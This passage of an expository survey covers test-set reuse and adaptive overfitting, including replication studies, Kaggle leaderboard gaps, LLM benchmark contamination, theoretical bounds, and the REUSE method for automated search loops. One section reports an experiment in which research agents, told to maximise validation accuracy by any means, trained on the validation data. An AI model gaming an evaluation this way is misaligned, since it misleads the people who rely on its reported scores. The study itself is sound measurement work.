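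Miller and colleagues drew 48 new articles from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's creators had used, in versions from around SQuAD's release in 2016. Crowd workers wrote 7,938 questions under almost the same instructions as before. The old and new scores differed by 1.5 points on average, and by no more than 2.7 points for 95% of the models. A straight line with slope 0.92 fitted the results closely, with no sign that the newest models were levelling off. Miller and colleagues see no evidence of adaptive overfitting.

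A slope of 0.92 is consistent with a small amount of inflation from test-set reuse. The best models in 2020 scored more than 40 points above the 2016 baseline on the original test set, and at that slope their lead was roughly three points smaller on the new questions. Errors in the new reference answers could also have reduced the lead, because such errors lower the scores of good models more than those of poor ones.

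Changing the source of the text mattered much more. On questions collected in the same way, the models lost an average of 3.8 points for *New York Times* articles, 14.0 for Reddit posts and 17.4 for Amazon reviews. The researchers also answered samples of the questions, and their own scores fell by no more than 3 points on any of the three sources.

### The lost MNIST digits

The MNIST handwritten digits come close to providing the second test set that Recht and colleagues wanted. MNIST's creators prepared 60,000 test digits in the early 1990s but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. Yadav and Bottou (*Cold Case*, 2019) reconstructed them from the original scans. The published description of the image processing was incomplete, so they adjusted their own version until its output matched the known training digits almost pixel for pixel.

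By then, researchers had published hundreds of results on the 10,000 public digits. Yadav and Bottou trained models on the standard training set and tested them on both groups. The table shows the error rates.

| Model | 10,000 public digits | 50,000 recovered digits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% | 0.24 points |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 0.33 points |
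| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% | 0.41 points |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 0.26 points |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 0.10 points |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 0.16 points |
| Best combination of networks | 0.24% | 0.32% | 0.08 points |

All the models did worse on the recovered digits, but by less than half a percentage point. The ranking was nearly the same. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 swapped places, but they had been only four errors apart on the public digits. The best hyperparameters for the nearest-neighbour method and the support vector machine were also the same on both sets.

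The differences are small in percentage points but large relative to the error rates, which are already very low on this benchmark. VGG-11's error rate, for example, was 43% higher on the recovered digits than on the public test set.

Overfitting may be only part of the explanation. All the models were tested on the same 10,000 public digits, so if those happened to be slightly easy, every score would be higher. The nearest-neighbour method has little to tune, yet its difference was larger than that of either modern network, which suggests that the selection of digits played some part. The public set is also not a simple random sample, since half of it consists of consecutive digits written by only 48 Census Bureau employees. However, Yadav and Bottou say these clean digits add little to the error rates.

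### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle competitions have two secret test sets, usually made by splitting one set of examples at random, which avoids the problem of matching a new set to an old one. Competitors submit answers for all the examples without knowing which ones count towards the public score. Since they get feedback only from the public part, the difference between a submission's public and private scores estimates its adaptivity gap.

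Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, used Kaggle's hidden scores to study 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 that scored entries by accuracy, which they examined at three levels.

They first plotted private accuracy against public accuracy for all submissions. In all but one competition, the points lay close to the line on which the two are equal. If competitors had mainly been fitting the public examples, public accuracy would have kept rising while private accuracy stalled.

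Next, they looked only at the 10% of submissions with the highest public accuracy, whose developers had probably adapted most to the feedback. The table gives the results for the four competitions with the most submissions.

| Competition | Submissions | Public examples | Private examples | Public score compared with private, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting outcomes | 35,247 | 249,344 | 249,343 | About equal |
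| Allstate insurance purchases | 24,532 | 59,657 | 139,199 | About 1 point higher |
| TensorFlow speech recognition | 24,263 | 3,171 | 155,365 | About 1 point lower |
| Cdiscount product images | 5,859 | 530,455 | 1,237,727 | About equal |

The speech competition had by far the smallest public set of the four, with more submissions than public examples, yet its public scores were too low. Across the competitions, Roelofs and colleagues estimated that any overfitting typically changed scores by less than one point.

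The third analysis tested whether the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce. It held a submission's total number of errors fixed and calculated how often a random split of the test examples would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. If chance were the only cause, and each submission had its own random split, these p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In most of the large competitions, far more were small than an even spread would produce, especially among the top 10% of submissions. A team's first submission, which could not reflect feedback on earlier ones, usually had a less extreme p-value.

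Because the test sets are so large, a gap can have a small p-value even when it is too small to matter. In the Allstate competition, accuracies were around 55%, and a random split would produce a gap with a standard deviation of 0.24 points. A gap of one point is more than four standard deviations and would arise by chance about once in 25,000 splits.

The submissions are also not independent, because each competition has only one split and many competitors use the same software libraries. If the public examples happen to suit a popular kind of model, thousands of similar submissions will have nearly the same gap and the same small p-value. The top 10% would have some excess even without adaptation, because picking submissions by their public scores favours those with lucky public scores. The p-values therefore show that independent random splits don't fully explain the gaps, but they can't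 separate adaptive overfitting from these other causes.

The other 86 competitions used measures such as AUROC. Kaggle had released only overall scores for these, so Roelofs and colleagues could not calculate p-values, but the plots looked similar. None of the 120 competitions involved regression.

### Competitions with tiny or uneven test sets

In five of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average public score was well above the average private one. In one, on detecting surfaces with a robot, the data was not split randomly into public and private sets. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but from only seven people. Of the remaining three, one had a public set of 90 examples, and the other two had private sets of 100 and 209. On 90 examples, the score of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so a large gap can easily arise by chance.

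Roelofs and colleagues do not count these competitions as cases of adaptive overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the best submissions. That is reasonable, but it means the reassuring result applies mainly to large test sets. They suggest a minimum of 10,000 examples, while noting that a reliable recommendation needs broader evidence. Many medical studies and the drug-discovery leaderboards use far fewer, and in the test-tuning experiments, inflation was largest on sets of several hundred examples.

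Individual competitors can overfit even when a competition seems to show little overfitting overall. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle contest on detecting the Higgs boson, with nearly 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score and led the public leaderboard, but finished eighth on the private one. Its public score had a sharp peak at certain settings that was absent from the private score. For similar reasons, *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI systems on old Kaggle competitions, compares them with private leaderboards instead of public ones.

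An entry can fall in rank without having overfitted, because chance can reorder entries with close scores. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search-engine benchmark, the entry that ranked first on 5,793 public queries ranked third or fourth on average across repeated resamples of a private set. But the private set had only 45 queries, too few to establish whether the entry had overfitted.

Kaggle's rules may reduce overfitting. Competitors know that scores on a hidden test set will decide the prizes, so they have a reason to ignore gains that look like luck. A company that advertises a model by its public benchmark score has no such reason if nobody will score the model on hidden data. The Kaggle results therefore provide little evidence of how much strong commercial incentives can inflate reported scores.

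### Language models and leaked test questions

Researchers in 2026 still cite these studies as evidence that heavy reuse does limited harm. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that popular benchmarks often stay useful for longer than worst-case theory would suggest. But the studies cover models trained on fixed datasets or fine-tuned for one task. Language models trained on large parts of the web may have seen the test questions, which makes their results harder to interpret. Newer models may be both more contaminated and more heavily selected on the test set, so a slope below 1 would no longer show which of the two was responsible.

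An early replication of this kind used GSM8k, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that some models scored up to 8 points lower on a new set of similar problems, while the scores of the most capable models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that were more likely to generate the original problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests that contamination was one of the causes. The rest of the drop could come from selection or other differences between models.

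*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) built a new version of part of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The paper checked statistically that the old and new questions could have come from the same distribution, so that the only relevant difference was that the old ones were public. It then tested 20 models and found measurable inflation in scores on the public questions. This design removes most of the distribution gap, but the remaining gap combines contamination and selection, because public questions can end up in training data and can also guide developers' choices.

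*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) also distinguishes training on the test examples from training too heavily on the type of task. A developer can train a model on thousands of generated problems in the style of a benchmark without leaking any of its questions, but the model may still do worse on other tests of the same ability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes a slower version of this in the research community, where researchers keep the methods that raise a popular benchmark's score and can overfit to it much as they would to a reused validation set.

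Contamination can be measured more directly when a model reproduces test material. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that, across 20 benchmarks, some base models, which have not had further training for particular uses, could complete test questions and supply reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for those examples lowered some models' scores substantially and changed their ranking. This adjustment corrects for some contamination but not for any optimism from selection. It may also lower scores too much, since a model might have answered some leaked questions correctly without having seen them.

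Another check is to compare results on public and private questions. For *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that combines several kinds of reasoning, the estimated abilities of 47 model configurations on the two sets correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public questions. For *GreekMMLU* (2026), a Greek-language benchmark, public and private scores correlated at about 0.99. These results show that the public and private questions are comparable, but they are weaker evidence about reuse because developers had had little time to adapt to the new benchmarks.

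A high correlation can also hide errors that matter to a developer. *Joint or Per-Option?* (2026) studies small models that choose from a fixed set of answers. Across 208 leaderboard entries, public and private scores had a correlation of 0.981, but the scatter around the best-fitting line was about a fifth as large as the spread between models, enough to reverse the order of close competitors. The test panels that the developers used during development overestimated the private scores of every model they released by 5.6 to 7.1 points and ranked two training methods in the wrong order. Selection may have contributed, but the panels may also have been easier than the private tests, and the two effects can't be separated from the scores alone.

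## Why ordinary reuse does less harm than theory allows

Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 published papers that report results on CIFAR-10, which has only 10,000 test images. Even if each paper had scored a single model, the worst-case error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$ would exceed 1, so in theory the scores could be meaningless. Yet the rankings barely changed on new test images, and Roelofs and colleagues found that overfitting on Kaggle usually inflated scores by less than one point.

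The theoretical worst case assumes an analyst who can choose among an enormous number of very different models and fully exploits every score. Researchers have proposed several reasons why real developers have a narrower choice or learn less from the scores.

### Models that fail on the same images

If two models nearly always succeed and fail together, a test set that overstates one also overstates the other, and the union bound counts the same bad luck twice. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, remove some of this double counting. For two models with noise $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$, a margin $t$ and any $s$ between 0 and $t$,

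$$P(\varepsilon_1 \ge t \text{ or } \varepsilon_2 \ge t) \le P(\varepsilon_1 \ge t-s) + P(\varepsilon_2 \ge t \text{ and } \varepsilon_1 < t-s)$$

The last event requires the two noise terms to differ by more than $s$. Only images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong can make them differ, so the event is very unlikely if there are few such images.

For a longer list, the method picks a set of reference models. Every model on the list must agree with one reference that is no better than itself and one that is no worse, where agreeing means that both are right or both are wrong on at least a share $\eta$ of new examples. If this takes $N_\eta$ references, the probability that any of the $k$ scores is off by $t$ or more is at most

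$$2N_\eta\, e^{-nt^2/2} + 2k\, e^{-\frac{nt}{4}\ln\left(1+\frac{t}{4(1-\eta)}\right)}$$

The first term counts only the references. The second counts every model, but it is tiny when $\eta$ is close to 1.

The researchers compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. At the models' average accuracy of 75.6%, this means that their errors have a correlation of about 0.59. By the earlier formula for correlated noise, the best score among many equally good models would then overstate accuracy by about a third less than if their errors were independent.

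Agreement between models has a smaller effect on the guarantee. At 85% agreement and a margin of one point, the general formula is weaker than the ordinary union bound, so Mania and colleagues calculated the probabilities numerically. Under the ordinary bound, up to 257,397 models could be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and all score within one point of their true accuracy, with 95% confidence. Accounting for agreement allows about four times as many models. But the margin depends only weakly on the number of models, so for the original 257,397 it would shrink by no more than about 5%.

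The number rises to about 100 million under the stronger assumption that every model gets the easy images right and the models err independently on the hard ones. To match the measured accuracy and agreement, about 65% of the images would have to be easy. In fact, all 66 models were right on only 27.8% of the images, although at least 60 were right on 55.9%. The models also share errors on the hard images, so Mania and colleagues expect the true number to be even larger.

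Models from a single search are similar too. In an automated search for CIFAR-10 architectures, 20 randomly chosen candidates averaged 96.8% accuracy, and pairs of them agreed on 97.5% of the images. They would have agreed on 93.8% if their errors were independent. The correlation between errors is again about 0.6, and the numerical bound allows about ten times as many models as the ordinary one.

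The theorem also applies to adaptive reuse, but the list must then include every model the developers would have built after any possible sequence of scores. With exact scores, the list can contain $(n+1)^{k-1}$ models after $k$ rounds. If enough of them are near-duplicates, the worst-case error could fall from order $\sqrt{k/n}$ to order $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$, as it does when organisers add noise. The measurements are only indirect evidence here, because agreement can't be measured between models that were never built.

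Similarity between models does not protect a benchmark if entrants deliberately submit different models. The random lists in the majority-vote attack agree on only half of the examples, the rate expected by chance. Mania and colleagues also studied only image classifiers and left open why the models are so similar.

### Tasks with many possible labels

On a task with $m$ equally likely classes, a random guess is right with probability $1/m$, and the accuracy of a list of random guesses on $n$ test examples has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{mn}$ when $m$ is large. With 10,000 examples, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points for two classes, 0.3 for ten and 0.03 for 1,000. A competitor who keeps the highest-scoring lists therefore gains less from each one when there are more classes.

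Feldman, Frostig and Hardt turn this into a limit on every possible attack in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Each score takes one of $n+1$ values, so $k$ scores can lead to at most $(n+1)^k$ different final answers. A union bound over all of them shows that a competitor who starts with no knowledge of the labels can beat $1/m$ by at most an amount of order

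$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k\ln n}{mn}},\ \frac{k \ln n}{n}\right\}$$

While the first term is larger, the achievable gain falls as one over the square root of the number of classes, so getting the same gain takes five times as many scores with ten classes as with two. This is a large effect, given that naming one of $m$ classes takes only $\log_2 m$ bits.

However, the benefit of having more classes stops growing once the number of scores $k$ passes about $n/m$, ignoring logarithms, where $n$ is the number of test images and $m$ the number of classes. ImageNet has 50,000 validation images and 1,000 classes, so this happens after about 50 scores. After that, a perfect attacker can learn roughly one more label per score, however many classes there are. After 5,000 scores, the limit on inflation in accuracy is on the order of 10 points for ImageNet and 22 points for a two-class task of the same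 size.

Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, proved that efficient attacks can reach this limit, up to logarithmic factors. In the simplest version, which uses one score, the competitor answers "class 1" for every example and switches every answer to "class 2" only if the score is below $1/m$. With $k$ scores, the competitor splits the examples into groups and makes the same choice for each group. The expected gain is at least $\frac18\sqrt{k/(mn)}$ for $k$ up to about $n/2m$.

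Few researchers would do this by accident. The score-weighted vote described earlier is a more natural attack. Feldman and his co-authors prove that with $m$ classes its gain is at least of order $\sqrt{k/(m^2n)}$, and conjecture that no attack that decides each example separately can do better. If they are right, the number of scores needed for a given gain grows as the square of the number of classes. In their simulations it grew more slowly, as $m$ to a power of about 1.2 or 1.3.

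They also attacked ImageNet, starting from a model that classified 75.1% of the images correctly. After 5,200 scores, the attack gained 0.42 points when it used the model's predicted probabilities for all the images. It gained 1.44 points when it targeted only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident, and 3.0 points when it also chose only between the model's two most likely classes for each image. The gain therefore depends on how many labels remain plausible after a good model has ruled out the rest, which may be only two or three for many images.

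The number of classes can't explain the Kaggle results on its own, because many of those competitions, including the ones scored by AUROC, had only two classes and still showed little overfitting.

### Researchers who use only part of the feedback

The majority-vote attack needs the result of every submission, but real researchers forget some results and ignore others. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* studies two such habits.

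A progressive analyst gives less weight to older results, multiplying the influence of everything learned earlier by a factor $\lambda$ below 1 in each round. People and computers store numbers with limited precision, so an old result eventually has no effect. Suppose each new score can shift the analyst's thinking by at most one unit, and the analyst tracks that thinking to the nearest 0.001. Then only the last 11 rounds matter if $\lambda$ is 0.5, and only the last 88 if it is 0.9. When only $K$ rounds matter, the error after $k$ questions is of order $\sqrt{K\log(k)/n}$, ignoring logarithms of $n$, even if the leaderboard reports nearly exact scores.

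A conservative analyst relies on early results and gives each new one less weight, as gradient descent with shrinking steps does. If the effect of a new score halves every round, scores after about the tenth make no difference at the same precision. The theorem for conservative analysts assumes that the organisers add noise to the scores. If the scores are exact, later models still depend on only the first few, so counting the possible answers gives a somewhat weaker guarantee.

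Both guarantees are easy to lose. An analyst who sees only the last few models and scores can overfit as much as one who sees them all, for example by recording older results in the design of each new model. Researchers do something similar when they reuse code, because a learning rate can stay in the code after they have forgotten the scores that led to it. Without the limit on precision, an analyst can also keep old results in ever smaller decimal places, and the paper proves that such an analyst can be fully adaptive. The paper doesn't measure how quickly real researchers forget.

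Some researchers may also respond only to new records. Blum and Hardt argued that this alone would improve the guarantee, because such researchers in effect apply the Ladder to themselves. Suppose a team scores 1,000 models on 10,000 examples and notices only which ones beat the previous best. With at most ten records, there are about $2^{71}$ possible histories, and the 95% margin is about 5.1 points. The margin rises to about 8.5 points if the team also uses the exact score of each record, and would be 18.7 points with a thousand unrestricted yes-or-no answers.

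This protection disappears if researchers study their failures or combine models that did not set records. It is also weaker on benchmarks with several criteria, where many models can each be the best under some weighting of the criteria.

### Models that take few words to describe

The number of evaluations matters less if the final model is simple to describe. Suppose that someone who has never seen the test set could build the model from one of $M$ possible messages. The union bound then covers the $M$ models that these messages specify, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ all of them satisfy

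$$|\hat{A}(f) - A(f)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The set of messages and the recipient's way of interpreting them must not depend on the test set, but developers can choose the message however they like, even after millions of evaluations. If $b$ bits are enough, then $M = 2^b$, and the error is at most of order $\sqrt{b/n}$.

Listing a neural network's parameters, or describing it in other obvious ways, takes too many bits to give a useful limit on how much it has overfit the test set. With 50,000 test examples, the bound on the gap between test accuracy and true accuracy reaches 100 percentage points at about 144,000 bits, which is enough to store only about 4,500 32-bit parameters. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) instead describes how to train the network. Whoever receives the description already has the training data and can start from new random weights,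 so the description doesn't need to include any parameters.

"Rip van Winkle's Razor" describes an imaginary referee who must reproduce the result. The referee is informed, which means knowing everything humanity knew up to the day the test set was created, and unbiased, which means knowing nothing discovered since. The title refers to the fictional character who slept for years. An ImageNet referee would understand "momentum 0.9" because momentum is an older training technique. The referee would need a full explanation of "batch normalization", a method of rescaling signals inside a network, because researchers invented it after the test set was created. It may also have become popular partly because it raised scores on this test set.

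Arora and Zhang counted English text at either one bit per character or ten bits per word, and turned equations and network designs into diagrams that they could encode. Batch normalization took about 100 bits, and the overall layout of the 152-layer network ResNet-152 took 86. They counted both with and without AlexNet's training procedures, because the referee might already know these from its developers' work on an earlier dataset.

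The table gives the range of results. An error here means the correct class is not among the model's five best guesses. The last column holds with 95% confidence.

| Model | Measured error | Length of description | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.39% to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.08% to 10.35% |

For ResNet-152, the optimism is therefore at most 2.9 to 5.0 points. These limits use a formula that is tighter when errors are rare. The simpler formula above would give about 5.5 points for the shortest description. The limits rule out severe overestimation, but they are too wide to show which of the two networks is better.

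The count also depends on judgement. Arora and Zhang chose the referee's vocabulary long after the test set appeared, when they knew which operations successful networks use, and a different vocabulary could make the descriptions longer. The guarantee applies to the network that the referee would train, not to the published weights, so if a result depends on a lucky seed, the message must include the seed. Picking one seed out of 10,000 adds only about 13 bits, but a model built from thousands of choices that happened to suit the test set would need a very long message.

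Arora and Zhang consider the other explanations less useful. They say that the idea that researchers forget old results is untestable and that the many-classes result relies on an unnatural distribution. They also object that the similarity result assumes independent mistakes on hard examples, but only the stronger of its two numerical bounds depends on that assumption.

### A test with research agents

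Human researchers can't forget a test set on request, but an AI agent can start again with no memory of earlier work. Bertran, Roth and Wu used this in June 2026 to test the description-length explanation in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*. Their agents all ran on Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic. The eight tasks included classifying images, predicting income from census data and training a small language model. For each task, the procedure was as follows:

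1. An explorer agent repeatedly changes a training program and receives the validation score of each new model, for up to several hundred rounds.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a second agent summarises the winning method in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
3. A new agent, the reproducer, receives only the summary and the training data, and trains a model without any tuning.
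4. The researchers compare the validation scores of the two models.

One summary listed an image classifier's layer sizes, dropout rate, learning rate and batch size, and specified no data augmentation. Across the eight tasks, 32-token and 64-token summaries each worked for 38 of 41 records. The failures were two of the seven ImageNet records and one of the eight CIFAR-10 records. The small language model involved about 30 non-standard choices, but a 16-token summary was enough to reproduce its performance. With eight tokens, performance fell sharply.

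However, the standard for success was loose. A reproducer passed if its score was no more than 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms, which is 4.7 points for an accuracy of 94%. Reproducers given no summary averaged 91.1% on a film-review classification task and 79.2% on the census task, close to the explorer's first results. In the one-bit experiment described below, the final models reached 94.3% and 81.9%. If the explorers in the main experiment ended at similar levels, reproducers with no summary would have passed on both tasks. The gene-expression task is stronger evidence because reproducers with no summary averaged only 61.8%, compared with about 75% for the best models, and all four summaries worked.

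The formal guarantee for a 32-token message is also weak. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the 95% margin is about 6.2 points with 50,000 validation examples and 19.6 points with 5,000. The calculation treats every string of tokens as equally likely, although most would make no sense as a training method. The guarantee covers only the reproducer's model, so the explorer's own score could still be inflated.

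In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, the agents did as well on held-out data with this one bit as with full scores, or slightly better. The researchers set limits of 50 models and seven records in advance. Within these limits, about 14 million sequences of answers end with a seventh record, so identifying one takes about 24 bits. This count gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models, which the table shows for the final model in each of the five classification tasks.

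| Task | Validation examples | Records | Final validation accuracy | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene expression | 20,000 | 7 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| Census income | 50,000 | 7 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 4 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 7 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 7 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

Across the records, the margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the validation and held-out scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The intervals for some early and late models did not overlap, so the improvement between them was real.

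These searches were short, and the guarantee weakens as a search gets longer. If a research community scored 10,000 models on 10,000 examples and set 100 records, the same counting method would give a margin of about 17 points, even if researchers learned only which models had set records.

The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit. They told the agents to maximise validation accuracy by any means and let them read the validation examples and labels. For some tasks, they also used a smaller validation set or added wrong labels. The agents trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the explorer in each of these 38 cases, but in only six of the other 64.

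This shows that a result can fail the reproduction test, but this case was easy to catch. The reproducers had no validation data to train on, so they could hardly have matched scores that came from training on it. Someone who selects too heavily on a reused test set might gain one or two points, and the 5% threshold would usually miss that.

Memorised data could also undermine the results. If Claude had seen the validation examples during its own training, it could use that knowledge without any summary. The researchers point out that the explorers improved gradually and that very short summaries worked less well, neither of which they would expect if Claude already knew the answers. They also banned pretrained networks on ImageNet. They accept that this does not settle the question and suggest repeating the test with data collected after Claude's training ended.

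Claude may also have learned which methods do well on these benchmarks without memorising any examples. In Arora and Zhang's terms, it is an informed referee but not an unbiased one. A popular technique can be named in a summary with one token, even if it became popular because it raised scores on CIFAR-10. For most of the tasks, the researchers made the validation and held-out sets by splitting the benchmark's standard evaluation data. Any past overfitting to that data would inflate both scores, so comparing them would not reveal it. The gene-expression data avoid this problem because the researchers generated them artificially.

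### How the explanations fit together

These explanations can all hold at once, and any one of them limits how much reuse can inflate the reported score if its assumptions hold. The worst case therefore requires the assumptions of all of them to fail. The random-guess vote comes close to meeting that requirement. Its lists of guesses are no more alike than chance would make them, it uses every score, and specifying which of 400 lists the competitor kept takes 400 bits. It also works best when there are only two classes.

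Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to involve several explanations. Some may share a cause, because researchers who start from the same few published methods will build models that are both similar and easy to describe. But models can have one property without the other. Thirteen bits are enough to specify any one of 8,192 random lists of answers, though the lists have little in common. Two models can also agree on 99% of 10,000 images, yet differ on the other 100 in ways that take a long message to describe. The protections therefore overlap to an unknown extent, so their effects can't simply be multiplied.

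Combining models can weaken several protections at once. Suppose a competitor submits 500 variants, picks the 50 with the best scores and averages their predictions. This uses many scores that were not records, and specifying the 50 variants takes about 230 bits. With 4,000 labels, the description-length margin is about 14 points, compared with 3.5 points for choosing a single variant. If the variants share most of their errors, their similarity will still keep the actual inflation small.

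These guarantees all allow more inflation than has been observed. Arora and Zhang's limit allows several points for a single network, whereas the Kaggle data suggest less than one. Part of the gap may arise because researchers often try changes that actually improve their models. The guarantees are also weak when the test set is small. With 100 examples, the margin is 23 points even for a model that can be described in ten bits.

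## Automated search against a fixed evaluation set

Some of these protections depend on human habits, such as forgetting old scores. A program can propose changes, score them and keep the best, round after round. If it builds each proposal on the last change it kept, a mistake in one round carries over into the next.

Agents for machine-learning engineering, which are language models that write and run code with little supervision, work this way. *MLE-World* (2026) describes AIDE, the starting point for most later agents of this kind. AIDE drafts a few programs that each train a model, repairs those that crash, and then makes one change at a time to the program with the best validation score. At the end, it submits the one that scored best on validation for grading on a hidden test set.

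The number of candidates a search can evaluate depends on how long each one takes to train. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an agent running one experiment at a time can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on demanding tasks. With small models, one run can evaluate more than a thousand candidates. Some systems also modify the agent itself, including its prompts, tools and code. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

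### Three sources of false improvements

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three reasons why an automated search loop accepts changes that do not help on new data. Suppose a program proposes eight changes in each of 200 rounds and accepts any that pass a statistical test with a 5% error rate, but none of the changes affects population performance.

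One source is selection within a round. If the eight scores vary independently, at least one useless change passes the test in 34% of rounds, and the program keeps whichever scored highest by luck. Another source is repeated testing. Over 200 rounds, the program would accept about 67 useless changes. Both problems would remain even if every round used new evaluation data. Statisticians correct for them by requiring stronger evidence in each of the 1,600 comparisons.

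The third source is adaptive reuse of the evaluation data, which Sun and colleagues call adaptive dependence. If earlier results on the same examples shaped a candidate, the true error rate can be much higher than 5%. Correcting for 1,600 comparisons does not solve this, just as a margin for 400 fixed models does not cover a majority vote over 400 lists.

### How REUSE works

Sun and colleagues' method, REUSE, controls all three sources. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, every change it accepts during a run is a real improvement on the population, however the program comes up with its proposals. Thresholdout and the Ladder release some scores, but REUSE releases only decisions:

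1. Before the search, set aside an evaluation set of $n$ tasks that had no influence on the starting system or on the program that proposes changes.
2. In each round, let the program propose up to $K$ changes, using separate development data and the earlier decisions.
3. Run the current system and each changed version on all $n$ tasks. Let $n_+$ be the number of tasks that only the changed version gets right, and $n_-$ the number that only the current system gets right.
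4. Calculate the probability of getting at least $n_+$ heads in $n_+ + n_-$ flips of a fair coin.
5. Accept a change if this probability is no higher than the limit for that round. If several changes pass, take the one with the largest gain.
6. Tell the program the decision and nothing else.

The third and fourth steps are a paired sign test. If a change does not help, each task on which the two versions differ is at least as likely to favour the current version as the changed one. If a large majority of these tasks favour the changed version, that is evidence that the change helps.

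The limit in the fifth step comes from counting the possible series of decisions, as in SparseValidate. If the development data and random choices are fixed, each series determines the current system and the set of candidates, so the union bound can cover every comparison that might arise.

Suppose the program has accepted $r$ changes before round $t$. Those acceptances could have happened in any of $\binom{t-1}{r}$ combinations of rounds, and each could have been any of $K$ candidates. That makes $\binom{t-1}{r}K^r$ possible histories, each with $K$ comparisons in the current round. If $\alpha$ is the total error allowed for the run, each comparison gets

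$$\delta_{t,r} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(r+1)(r+2)\,\binom{t-1}{r}\,K^{r+1}}$$

The factors $1/[t(t+1)]$ sum to 1 over all rounds, and the factors $1/[(r+1)(r+2)]$ sum to 1 over all numbers of acceptances, so the total error cannot exceed $\alpha$. In the experiments, REUSE uses half of each $\delta_{t,r}$ as the limit for the sign test and the other half for a lower bound on the size of the improvement.

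For example, in round 3, suppose there are two candidates per round, one earlier acceptance and $\alpha = 0.05$. The accepted change could be either candidate from round 1 or either from round 2, so there are four possible histories. Each has two candidates to test in round 3, which makes eight comparisons. Each comparison gets $0.05/(12 \times 6 \times 8)$, or about 0.000087, and the limit for the sign test is half of that.

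The table shows what such limits mean for an evaluation set of 2,000 tasks when the two versions differ on 200 of them.

| Test | Limit | Wins needed out of 200 | Lead in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary test | 0.05 | 113 | 1.3 points |
| Correction for 1,600 comparisons | 0.00003 | 129 | 2.9 points |
| REUSE, round 1, eight candidates | 0.0008 | 123 | 2.3 points |
| REUSE, round 10 after two acceptances, eight candidates | 0.000000001 | 143 | 4.3 points |
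| REUSE, first test, one candidate | 0.006 | 119 | 1.9 points |
| REUSE, third test after two acceptances, one candidate | 0.00017 | 126 | 2.6 points |

Testing eight candidates in every round soon becomes very demanding because the number of possible histories grows quickly. The last two rows show a less demanding approach, in which the program uses development data to choose one candidate before each test. $K$ is then 1, and there are far fewer histories to cover.

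Sun and colleagues prove that the evidence required must grow in roughly this way for a class of rules that accept a change when a standardised gain exceeds a threshold. Their proof uses a version of the majority-vote attack that relies on decisions instead of scores. A program attaches a random variation to each small real improvement. The variation has no effect on population performance, but an acceptance suggests that it suits the evaluation set by chance. After enough acceptances, the program combines these variations into a candidate with no real improvement, which the rule accepts if the threshold has risen too slowly.

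### The experiment with REUSE

Sun and colleagues tested the method on Covertype, a dataset that describes patches of forest by 54 features, such as elevation and soil type. The task was to predict whether a patch has one particular type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight new configurations of a standard classifier, each changing at most two settings.

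The classifiers trained on 50,000 examples, and the language model saw results on another 20,000 development examples. The evaluation set had 2,000 or 10,000 examples, with 30 runs for each size. The researchers used another 50,000 examples to measure real improvement and counted an accepted change as false if it did not raise accuracy on them.

They compared REUSE with seven other rules. Five accept whichever change has the largest positive gain on the evaluation set, but differ in which configuration they modify next. The simplest, best of round, always modifies the current system, while Elite picks at random from the four highest-scoring configurations so far. The other two require a significant gain. One tests every candidate at the 5% level, and the other applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by 1,600. All seven show the language model the evaluation scores.

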